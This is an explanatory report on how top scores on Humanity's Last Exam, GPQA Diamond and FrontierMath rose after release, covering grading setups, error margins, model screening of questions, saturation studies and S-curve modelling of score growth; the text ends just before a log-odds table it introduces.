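# How scores on hard expert-level benchmarks rise after release, and why public tables trail laboratories' own results

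## What expert-level benchmarks are and who reports the scores

An expert-written benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, written by specialists, that researchers use to score AI models. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate written answers. Specialists began writing these benchmarks because older tests had become saturated, meaning that every strong model scored near the top and the scores could no longer be used to rank them. On MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a popular test across academic subjects, the leading models now answer more than 90% of questions correctly. The harder replacements have tended to saturate too, with scores that start low and climb within a year or two, and public tables can lag behind the results AI laboratories measure in-house.

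People often cite three of these benchmarks in claims about AI progress: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. They differ in subject, size and method of automatic grading.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Outside specialists wrote the questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the two organisations published with the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. To attract contributors, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone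 with an accepted question. They accepted only questions that leading models of the day had failed, and they kept a set of questions private.

The public set has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, though mathematics makes up 41% of it and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. About 14% of the questions include an image that the model must interpret. Multiple-choice questions, which have five or more options, make up 24% of the set, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question, from ecology, is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another shows a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script, which the model must translate.

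Short answers create a grading problem, since "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer and a plain text comparison would reject one of them. HLE's organisers therefore use a second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as a judge. The model under test must write an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The judge then receives the question, the response and the official answer from the answer key. It extracts the final answer, compares it with the key and returns yes or no, with a small margin of error for numerical problems. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or to argue for a different answer, so the judge needs little expertise of its own and everything hangs on the key. (The stated confidence goes into a separate measure of overconfidence and does not affect the score.)

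Scale Labs warns on its public results page for *Humanity's Last Exam* that a different judge model or judging prompt could change results slightly in edge cases, such as how precise a number has to be. It asks other testers to document which judge model and prompt they use.

### GPQA Diamond

David Rein and seven co-authors published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. According to AI-Radar's reference entry *GPQA*, experts with PhDs in biology, chemistry and physics wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, and other experts checked them. "Google-proof" means that a non-expert with a search engine and plenty of time should still fail. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

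Most published scores are for the "Diamond" set, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond*, the results page of the independent testing company Vals AI, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, gives human scores for the Diamond set of 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. AI-Radar gives the same figures for the full GPQA, which seems more likely to be correct, since a 65% expert score makes little sense on questions that experts had to answer correctly for them to be included.

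A typical physics question describes two quantum states, one lasting about a billionth of a second and the other ten times as long, and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell the states apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has a spread of energies, estimate that spread, and pick the option that exceeds it.

Vals AI prompts the model to reason step by step and end with a set phrase containing the letter of its chosen answer. A program, not a judge, then searches the reply for that phrase and checks the letter. A model that solved a physics problem correctly but worded its ending differently would presumably get no credit.

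### FrontierMath

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* as a set of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers, and Fields Medalists. OpenAI paid for much of this work. It commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see most of the solutions, which is awkward because its own models are tested on the benchmark.

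Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. After a large revision in June 2026, the current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch has made ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4 public. Unless it states otherwise, it scores models on the private problems, of which there are 285 in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4.

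One of the sample problems asks for a prime number p for which a certain sequence of integers, each computed from earlier ones, is continuous in the "p-adic" sense, where two numbers are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of p. The answer is a single number that a script can check. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted answers like this, either large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so that a guess made without doing the mathematics would be right less than 1% of the time.

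The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer and must finish within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else, including no submission, earns zero. Before submitting, the model may run Python code to test ideas, up to a limit of a million tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). Epoch AI forces it to submit at 660,000 tokens.

### A score belongs to a model and a test setup

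A score is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly under stated conditions. These conditions are the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computation allowed and the method of grading. The same model can score differently on the same questions if the conditions change. For example, when Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, the model scored 85.86% with its extended reasoning mode on and 79.55% with it off.

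A score can depend on mundane parts of the test setup, such as the network connection. When Epoch tested Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, the connection to xAI's servers caused errors on 8 of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that such problems went straight to scoring, where they were generally marked incorrect. Grok 4's published score was 2%, or one problem solved, though it might have failed the eight affected problems even without the errors.

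The question set can vary too. DeepSeek R1 cannot read images, so HLE's organisers scored it on the text-only questions and noted this in its row of the table. A claim about the frontier score, the best score by any model up to a given date, therefore needs to state the question set and test setup.

### How much of a score is luck

Even with the setup fixed, a benchmark is only a sample of the questions that its authors could have written, and a model may do better or worse on this sample than on another of equal difficulty. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin is

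1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The top HLE score in the Scale Labs table is 54.80% on 2,500 questions, with a printed margin of ±1.94 percentage points. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives almost the same margin: 1.96 × √(0.548 × 0.452 / 2,500) ≈ 0.0195, or 1.95 points. Scale counts one model as significantly better than another only if their intervals do not overlap, which on HLE takes a gap of nearly four points when scores are near 50%. By that rule, the models in second to sixth place, which score between 46.5% and 44.3%, are tied.

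Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 are much coarser. Each of its 43 problems is worth 2.3 points, or 2.4 if only the 41 private ones are counted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads Tier 4 with 88% in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the June newsletter that introduced the revised set. The formula gives that score a margin of about ±10 points, roughly five times the margin on HLE. The formula also works poorly near the ends of the scale, since it gives a model that answers everything correctly a margin of zero.

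Results also vary from one run to the next. Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the older Tier 4 set twice, once through the ordinary web app and once through Epoch's own testing software. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) each time, but not the same six, for a total of eight different problems across both runs. It led Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* rightly treats as no significant difference.

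Scale's "±" is a 95% margin, or 1.96 standard errors, while Epoch AI's is a single standard error. For example, Epoch lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% (±3%) on the 290 private problems of the old Tiers 1–3. The standard error for that score is 2.9 points, and the 95% margin is 5.6. A reader comparing the two organisations' tables has to roughly double Epoch's margins first.

### Who publishes the figures

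A score is internal if the model's developer measures it, whether or not the model has been released, and independent if someone else does. The public learns of both through four kinds of source.

Developers publish internal scores in launch announcements and in system cards, the documents on testing and risks that accompany a model. A developer can test a model months before outsiders can use it, and it chooses the test setup and which results to publish. OpenAI evaluated o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath without Epoch AI's involvement, and its results differed from Epoch's. Epoch says the results may differ because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and prompts), used more computation while the model answered, or tested on a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290).

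Independent evaluators such as Vals AI, Artificial Analysis and Epoch run many models through nearly the same setup, so the scores in each table are easier to compare with each other than with a developer's figure. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the benchmark is saturated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads its final table at 95.45%. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%, but Vals AI's table does not include that model. Evaluators are not always fully independent of developers. xAI paid for Epoch's Grok 4 evaluation and supplied computing credits, though Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept control of what it published. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI gave Epoch access to the model before its release, so an independent score can be produced before launch.

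Benchmark authors often keep their own table of scores. Scale keeps the one for HLE, using the same judge and prompt for all models. Anyone can download HLE's public questions and run them, so scores from other testers also circulate. The organisation that wrote FrontierMath is also its main independent evaluator, and because most of the problems are private, few others could check that organisation's results.

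All other sources are secondary. They are news stories, newsletters, reference sites and comparison tables that repeat figures measured elsewhere. Even careful sources can repeat figures inaccurately. Epoch AI's description of HLE puts the share of multiple-choice questions at about 20% and the share with images at about 10%, while the HLE paper gives 24% and 14%. That discrepancy matters little, but a headline score reported without its test setup can mislead readers badly.

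Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for one leading model from each of eight developers. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The widest gap in a developer's favour was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% published and 67% measured. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would have missed inflation of that size. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves (Mistral's came from a third party). Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was a little over a point. This hints at a slight upward bias, perhaps because developers choose setups that suit their models, but it is far too small to explain the rise in a benchmark's scores. Epoch could run all eight models itself, but outsiders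 usually have to rely on the developer's score for an unreleased model.

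## How far scores have risen in the first year and after

The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 30 percentage points in the benchmark's first year. Scores on FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond rose faster, and Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated about 14 months after its release. For some of these gains, the questions or the test setup changed between the earlier and later scores, so the tables below give the conditions for each score.

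### Humanity's Last Exam

No leading model reached 10% when HLE came out in January 2025. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 8.0%. Soon afterwards the smaller o3-mini scored 13.4% on just the questions without images. HLE's organisers warned that small changes in scores this close to zero mean little, because models sometimes guess right.

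A year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's own results with 38.3%. In *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제*, the Korean journalist 전 (2026) reports 29.9% for GPT-5.2, 25.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 21.8% for DeepSeek 3.2 from the same results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also gives the 38.3% figure and reports a gain of 30 points in one year.

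All of these are scores for models working without tools. Scale's table leaves out models that can search the web or run code, and Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* because of that omission. Developers' own scores often come without this detail. The directory There's An AI For That lists them with dates but does not specify which runs used tools, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without specifying whether it used them. This report's table therefore lists such scores in a separate column. It also includes the top score from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* and the top score from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), which covers the slightly different question set that Scale used until April 2025. For models in the HLE paper, the date given is the release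 date of the model or the benchmark, whichever is later.

| Date | Model | Question set | Score without tools | Score with tools, or tools not stated | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | Final set | 2.7% | | HLE's organisers |
| January 2025 | o1 | Final set | 8.0% | | HLE's organisers |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | Text-only questions | 13.4% | | HLE's organisers |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Final set | 21.6% | | HLE's organisers |
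| April 2025 | Top entry in Scale's table | Preview set | 18.8% | | Scale AI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Final set | | 44.4% | xAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Final set | 25.3% | | HLE's organisers |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Final set | 38.3% | | Center for AI Safety |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Final set | | 48.4% | Google |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Final set | | 46.9% | Anthropic |
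| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Final set | | 54.0% | Moonshot AI |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Final set | | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Top entry in Scale's table | Final set | 54.8% | | Scale Labs |

Mixing the two score columns by taking xAI's 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy as the frontier score would make HLE scores appear to rise 36 points within six months and then stay flat until February 2026. The public results for January 2026, which the University of Sydney (2026) quotes, list the ordinary Grok 4 at 24.5%. Grok 4 Heavy is a more expensive version of that model, so the 20-point difference reflects xAI's setup as well as the questions.

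The frontier score is also the score of a single model, and on HLE that model has tended to be well ahead of the rest. In April 2025 the leader in Scale's table had 18.8% and the runner-up 9.2%. The gap was 8 points in January 2026 and again in November. Newer models also don't always beat older ones. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after HLE's release and scored 7.8%, slightly below o1. Measured by the second-best model that could take the whole test, the first year's gain is about 25 points (from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 4.6% to GPT-5.2's 29.9%) instead of 30. That is still a steep rise, but the 30-point figure somewhat overstates the progress of the field as a whole.

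Whether the climb has slowed since then depends on whose table one uses. The 54.8% in Scale's table is 16.5 points above the 38.3% of January 2026, a rise over ten months of about 20 points a year. Artificial Analysis measured 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, a rise of 23 points from the same start in nine months, which would be as fast as the first year. Both calculations compare scores from different testers, so either could be off by a few points. Either way, a leading score quickly becomes ordinary. GPT-5's 25.3% would rank only fifteenth in Scale's November table.

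Overconfidence has fallen along with the error rate. At launch the calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, was between 73% and 89%. In Scale Labs' November table it is 39% for the leader and 20% for the runner-up. Much of the leader's improvement could come from higher accuracy alone. A model whose stated confidence was always 93% would be off by 85 points if it scored 8%, but by only 38 points if it scored 55%. The runner-up answers fewer questions correctly and has a much smaller calibration error, so its stated confidence must be lower when it is likely to be wrong.

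These scores are still below saturation. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, some 30 points above the best model in either table. Even so, testers have begun to switch to another version of the test. Scale Labs now runs HLE (Diamond), on which the top three scores are 60.6%, 55.0% and, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 53.2%. Their margins of error of about 3 points imply roughly 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, lists HLE-Diamond as part of the company's main index and the original HLE under "legacy" tests, next to GPQA Diamond.

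### FrontierMath

FrontierMath scores started even lower, at under 2% for every model when the benchmark launched in November 2024, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). A month later OpenAI claimed about 25% for o3 in a test it ran itself. Independently measured scores took longer to reach that level. Epoch measured 10% on Tiers 1–3 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a year after the benchmark's launch.

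Epoch announced Tier 4, the research-level set, later, in July 2025. Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* records that the best model that day was OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved three of the 48 private problems (6.25%). The first big jump came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, including four that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By May 2026 the best reported score on the old set was 48%.

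Epoch then replaced the question set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, on the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on Tier 4. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

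| Date | Model | Tier | Question set | Tools | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at launch | Original problems | Launch set | Not stated | Under 2% | Epoch AI, in Digital Applied |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1–3 | Old | Python | 10% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1–3 | Old | Python | 38% | Epoch AI |
| **June 2026** | Claude Fable 5 | 1–3 | **Corrected** | Python | 87% | Epoch AI, in The Decoder |
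| July 2025 | o4-mini | 4 | Old | Python | 6% | Epoch AI, in Manifold |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 4 | Old | Python | 13% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | Old | Python | 19% | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | Old | ChatGPT website | 31% | Epoch AI, in The Decoder |
| **June 2026** | Claude Fable 5 | 4 | **Corrected** | Python | 88% | Epoch AI, in The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | Corrected | Not stated | 97.6% | Reported by 量子位 |

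The 40-point rise in the frontier score on Tier 4 between May and June 2026 is the hardest part of this record to interpret. The leading system and the questions changed together, so the rise does not measure one month of progress. Scores did rise on each set separately. The frontier score went from 6% to 48% in ten months on the old set, and from 88% to 97.6% in three months on the corrected set.

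Smaller changes affect the earlier rows. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models kept running out, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro probably had different limits. Connection errors also prevented Gemini 3 Pro from completing three of the 48 Tier 4 problems, which Epoch marked as wrong after at least ten retries. If it had solved all three, its score would have been 25% instead of 19%.

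The report of Tier 4's end combines two achievements. Astra scored 97.6% by solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. According to 量子位, it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so at least one AI has now solved each problem. The 97.6% is the better measure of what one model can do, because the count of problems that at least one AI has solved includes every model's successes, even lucky ones, and can only go up. That count was eight before Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro in autumn 2025, when no single model scored much above 10%.

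### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has the longest and simplest record of the three. Models normally take it without tools. Rein and his co-authors reported in their 2023 paper that their strongest baseline, using GPT-4, scored 39%. That score was on the wider GPQA, not the Diamond subset, so the first step in the table is approximate.

| Date | Model | Question set | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
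| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Wider GPQA | 39% | GPQA's authors |
| December 2024 | o3 | Diamond | 87.7% | OpenAI, in Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | Best model of the year | Diamond | 93% | Epoch AI, in Stanford HAI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Diamond | 95.45% | Vals AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The frontier score rose by 49 points in the first 13 months and by less than 9 in the 21 months after that. The later gain is a poor measure of how fast models were improving, because only 12 points were left to gain after o3. The earlier gain is impressive even after allowing for guesses. GPT-4 had covered about a fifth of the distance from chance (25%) to a perfect score, and o3 covered more than four fifths.

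OpenAI published its own score for o3 about four months before it released the model. Stanford HAI names o3 as the first model to exceed the human level, which it puts at 81.2%, the score of the expert validators on the Diamond set. Anyone who counted only publicly available models would have given a later date for this.

### The first years compared

The frontier score rose about 49 points on GPQA in 13 months. In 12 months, it rose about 36 points on FrontierMath's original tiers and 30 on HLE. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, it rose more than 80 points in the first 11 months if scores from before and after the change of question set are treated as comparable, and at least 40 if they are not.

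The gap between HLE and Tier 4 must come largely from the tests and how testers ran them, rather than from when they were released. Tier 4 was released half a year later, when models were better, but the two started at similar scores, and for most of the record the same generations of models took both. HLE's no-tools frontier score rose from 25% in August 2025 to 55% in November 2026, while Tier 4's rose from 6% to 98% over nearly the same period. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on research-level mathematics in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 59.1% on HLE in Artificial Analysis' table in October. Difficulty for experts is therefore a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days, while an HLE question may be about the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology.

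### How typical this is

Three famous benchmarks are a biased sample, because people cite them partly for how much their scores have moved. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and kept only those that were text-based and had clear scoring and a usable public table. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, authorship and known faults.

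Their definition of saturation is stricter in one way than the ordinary one. The best models must be statistically indistinguishable and also close to the benchmark's ceiling. To measure it, they take the best score *s₁*, the fifth-best score *s₅* and the number of questions *n*, and compute

SE = √( [s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE estimates how much the gap between the two models could vary by chance, and R is the gap divided by SE. The index is 1 when the top five models are level, because R is then zero, and it falls towards zero as their scores move apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher.

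For example, the best score in Scale's HLE table for November 2026 is 0.548, and the fifth-best is 0.445. These scores and the square root of 2,500, which is 50, give an SE of about 0.099 and an R of about 1.03. The resulting index is 0.34, which is in the band that Akhtar and colleagues call moderate.

Akhtar and colleagues used √n in the formula, where ordinary statistics would use *n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. With *n* instead, HLE's index drops from 0.34 to practically zero. In their own check across the sample, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changes (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% keep the same label on the scale from "very low" to "very high". The index is therefore decent evidence that one benchmark is more crowded at the top than another, but much weaker evidence of how many benchmarks have saturated.

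Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 score 0.7 or more on the index, and 14 of those score at least 0.9. Some of the 29 may not be near their ceilings, because the formula uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. Five models clustered at 20% would therefore produce a high index, just as five models at 97% would. The paper calls the first case stagnation and concedes that the two are hard to separate in practice.

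Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% are already saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend is not statistically significant. However, age is one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that considers all the properties together. The other is size, as benchmarks with more questions are less saturated. This is partly because the index's formula includes size, so a larger test gets a lower index for the same gap between models.

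Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones, and concluded that hiding the questions does not prevent saturation. FrontierMath's Tier 4 fits this finding, since most of its problems are private and it saturated while the public HLE did not. However, the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to support much of a conclusion either way. Private questions may still make a score more trustworthy, even if they don't keep it low.

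In the second comparison, benchmarks that specialists wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated in the raw figures, but they were also older, and the study could not fully separate the effect of crowdsourcing from that of age. Expert authorship probably delays saturation somewhat. Tier 4, which had expert authors and private problems, lasted 14 months.

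Deveci and Ataman (2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler count. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, they collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks by August 2025. They called a benchmark saturated once any model reached 80%, and 27 met that definition. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years.

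Deveci and Ataman conclude that models have passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but they list ten of those benchmarks as unsolved and at most 27 as solved, so more than a quarter remained unsolved. They also noticed that developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. A sample built from developers' announcements therefore depends on what developers choose to report. It will include many tests that developers currently find useful for showing off their models, and few that everyone abandoned because scores did not rise.

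An 80% score is a crude threshold, but it allows the three benchmarks to be compared. Scores on GPQA Diamond passed 80% within 13 months of release. On FrontierMath's corrected questions, scores passed 80% within 11 months of release for Tier 4 and within 19 months for the lower tiers. Scores on HLE have not passed 80% after 22 months.

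## Why scores start near zero and then climb quickly

Scores on HLE began below 10% partly because its organisers had removed the questions that leading models could answer. This filtering doesn't explain the later climb, whose shape comes largely from how percentage scores change with ability. The score hardly moves while nearly all the questions are too hard, then rises quickly once models become able to answer many of them, so steady improvement can look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

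### How HLE's organisers screened the questions

When a contributor submitted a question to HLE, the organisers' website first tested it on several leading models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions went to those four and to o1-mini and o1-preview, which cannot read images. GPT-4o also judged each model's answer against the contributor's. Admitting a question to a benchmark only if chosen models fail it is called model screening.

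Under the rule, every model had to get a question wrong if it had a short exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Elsewhere, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* instead requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The two versions can conflict. If one of four models picks the right option out of five, the models' average is 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing.

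Contributors could rewrite a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as varying the number of answer options. In its launch announcement, Scale AI reported more than 70,000 trial questions, of which about 13,000 went on to human reviewers because the models failed to answer them correctly.

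The questions needed reviewers because a model can fail a question that doesn't test advanced knowledge. All the reviewers had graduate degrees, and each question received one to three reviews. They also had to check that the models had really failed, because the automatic comparison sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong. In a second round, the organisers and the best reviewers chose among the questions that had done well in the first. The reviewers' scoring guide, included in the preprint of the HLE paper from Scale Labs, gives a low mark to questions that are hard only because they need a long calculation, which a model cannot do without a calculator.

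The reviews reduced the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates, and the organisers released 3,000 of these in January 2025. They later cut the public set to 2,500 by removing faulty questions and those that were easy to answer with a web search. To find the searchable ones, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then checked them by hand. Leading models scored about the same before and after this last step.

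### How far screening lowers a score

A simple model shows how much a screen can lower scores without any change in the models. Suppose that each question has its own chance of being solved on one attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, a standard way to describe quantities between 0 and 1. The average chance is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each failed attempt makes it likelier that the question is a hard one, and mathematically it adds 1 to *b*. After *m* failed attempts, the expected score on a retest is therefore

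*a* / (*a* + *b* + *m*)

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.8, models solve 10% of the questions on average, and nearly half of the questions have less than a 1% chance of being solved. If the organisers keep only the questions that one attempt failed to solve, the expected score on a retest is 6.7%. If they require five failed attempts, it is 2.9%. With four models, the number HLE used for image questions, the expected score would be 3.3%, and with six, the number it used for text questions, 2.5%. The score stays above zero because some of the failures were bad luck, and the same model may succeed next time.

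The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and the models equally able, but neither is true of HLE. OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o1-preview are closely related and probably fail on many of the same questions, so their three failures are weaker evidence that a question is hard than three independent failures would be. Contributors who kept rewriting a question until every model failed also let in some questions that the models only just missed. Both effects would make real retest scores higher than the formula predicts.

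HLE's screen was also much harsher than the one in this example. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.8, about 74% of the questions would survive five attempts, but only 13,000 of HLE's 70,000, or 19%, got through. If *a* + *b* stays at 2, a 19% survival rate requires *a* to be about 0.95 and *b* about 1.05. Models would then have solved 47.5% of the original questions and 13.6% of the survivors. This estimate is crude, since the 70,000 probably include several versions of the same question, but it suggests that screening lowered the scores by tens of points, compared with seven in the first example.

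The actual launch scores of the four main screening models were lower still, between 2.7% and 8.0%. One possible reason is that the reviewers went on to discard most of the remaining questions and preferred the harder ones. HLE's organisers say the low scores are "partially by design". They got these scores by running the models again on the finished set, so the scores already include correct answers to questions that the models had missed through bad luck during screening, and later gains must have some other source.

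### Why the first few points mean little

Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of HLE and have five or more options each, so a program that guessed on those and left the rest blank would score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. The organisers found that models did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the others, which is consistent with some correct answers being guesses. Summer Yue, Scale AI's director of research, said at the launch that the scores below 10% could be due to randomness. This is why the organisers warned about small changes near zero.

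Models that were not used to screen the questions also have an advantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 10 questions out of 100, including six that both solve. If the organisers screen the questions with A alone, they remove the 10 that A solved and keep 90. A now scores 0%, while B solves four of the 90 and scores 4.4%. If B came out a few months after A, the result would look like progress, although the two models are equally good.

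DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini were not among the models used to screen HLE's questions. On the text-only questions, R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%, compared with 7.8% for o1, which was used in the screening. R1's lead over o1 is within the margin of error. The preprint's launch table includes two other models that were not used in the screening, Grok 2 (3.0%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (6.6%). Both scored below o1, so being left out of the screening was not enough to put a model ahead.

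o3-mini's lead is too large to be chance, and it comes mainly from mathematics and physics. It scored 18.6% in mathematics and 15.3% in physics, where o1 scored about 7% in each, but it did worse than o1 in chemistry and the humanities. o3-mini may simply have been better at mathematics, or o1 may also have been good at it but the screen had removed the problems it could solve. The launch scores are consistent with both explanations.

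No model released since then was used in the screening either. The screening therefore slightly biases comparisons between o1 and newer models in favour of the newer ones, but it does not bias comparisons among the newer models.

### The S-shaped curve

Test designers have long had a way to relate ability to scores. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of mathematical models that explain people's answers by a trait that nobody can observe directly, and that place both the people and the questions on one continuous scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The same idea can be applied to a whole benchmark:

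score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, and its graph is a stretched S. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%, and the curve is at its steepest. The constant *k* sets how steep it is. A small gain in ability adds about 3.4 times as many points at a score of 50% as at 8%, and nearly 13 times as many as at 2%.

Converting scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, turns this curve into a straight line. A given gain in ability always adds the same amount to a benchmark's log-odds, but the number of percentage points it adds depends on the starting score. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a score from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

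How steeply scores climb depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the trade-off for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the benchmark measures ability precisely, but only over a narrow range that models will pass through quickly. Varying the difficulty widens the range but makes the measurement less precise. Model screening removes the easiest questions, so a screened benchmark has few on which weaker models could show gradual improvement. A wide spread of difficulty may also be one reason why scores on HLE, which covers over a hundred subjects, have climbed more slowly than scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

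The S-curve can start above zero. On GPQA Diamond, random guessing scores 25%, so the curve runs from 25% to 100%, with its midpoint at 62.5%.

### HLE's climb in log-odds

The table below converts three of HLE's no-tools scores to log-odds. The HLE paper tested the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. The gaps between successive models are about 7.7 and 3.4 months.

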